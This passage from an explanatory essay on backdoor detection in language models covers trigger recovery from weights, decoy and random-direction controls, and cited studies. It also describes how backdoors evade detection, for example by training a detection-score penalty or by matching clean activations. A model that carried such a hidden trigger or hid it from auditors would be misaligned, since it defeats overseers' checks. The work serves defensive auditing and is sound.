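That token also occurs in two of the decoys, "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:", which came with honest answers. So the result can't show that the model learned to respond to the combination of "Quartz" and "ledger". Testing the model's answers after the trigger and each decoy would show whether it did. The method could also be finding words the model learned to recognize, as happened with "BadMagic" in Petrowitsch and colleagues' control model. In an earlier set of six triggers, Khilar tried a "prefix-aware" reference,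 presumably a clean model that had seen the prefixes. The method then returned a word from a decoy in two cases.

Khilar calls the signal a correlate of the trigger, not its mechanism. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 0.97. In one Qwen model, later training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked its trigger first. Conversely, when Khilar added the detection score to the training objective as a penalty, the backdoor still worked every time, but the method failed on both triggers at every penalty strength.

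### Random directions as controls

Khilar also tried to remove backdoors by stopping the early layers from reading the recovered token. Across 17 models, this reduced the average ASR from 1.00 to 0.14. Doing the same with a random token reduced it to 0.65, so about 0.35 of the 0.86 drop can't be attributed to recovering the right token.

Random directions play the same part when researchers steer a model by adding a direction to its activations. A large enough push in any direction disturbs the model and may stop it from producing the target behaviour. The effect that belongs to a particular direction v is

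specific effect(v) = fall in ASR with v − mean fall with random directions of the same size

This has the same form as behavioural selectivity. Suppose steering along a promising direction cuts the ASR from 95% to 40%, while random directions cut it to 45% on average. Then only 5 points of the 55-point drop are specific to the promising direction.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested whether a probe direction could switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They took the direction, which is built from six questions, from an Anthropic post about catching backdoored models. It worked no better than random directions. No single intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model.

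The probe may still detect backdoors, since a direction can be a good detector without controlling the behaviour, like the attention features in Gaperon. Without the random directions for comparison, any drop in the ASR could have looked like evidence that the probe had found the backdoor's mechanism.

A direction built from the trigger worked better, although an ordinary user wouldn't know the trigger. An evaluator with a candidate trigger could use this test. But random directions are a lenient control for it, just as unrelated strings are a lenient control for a trigger. A direction built the same way from a control string would be a stricter control, because both directions would reflect the effect of adding odd text to a prompt.

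Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. An evaluator who relied on those benchmarks might mistake a damaged model for a repaired one.

### Can internal evidence replace behavioural tests?

Internal evidence can't replace behavioural tests, at least with current methods. Showing that a model has learned a trigger requires knowing what it does when only the trigger changes, and internal signals can be present without a backdoor. A backdoor can also leave little for these methods to find. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoored models trained so that their activations on poisoned examples match those of clean models.

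Internal methods are more useful for suggesting triggers to test. An evaluator who recovers "ledger" from the weights can try likely completions and then build a contrast set around any that work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model. They report that this helps auditors find hidden behaviours, including in models with planted backdoors.

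Results are weaker when the trigger is based on meaning or the backdoor is more realistic. In a 2025 post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify semantic triggers from a model's internals, already knowing the target behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

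Internal evidence can also strengthen a behavioural result when it leads to predictions that could fail. If a Gaperon feature detects the French trigger, the near misses that activate it most should also produce the most French. Removing a feature that carries the trigger's signal should stop the unrequested switch to French but leave the model able to translate into French on request. If removal stopped both, the feature would be part of the model's general ability to write French, even if it separated triggered prompts from other text well.
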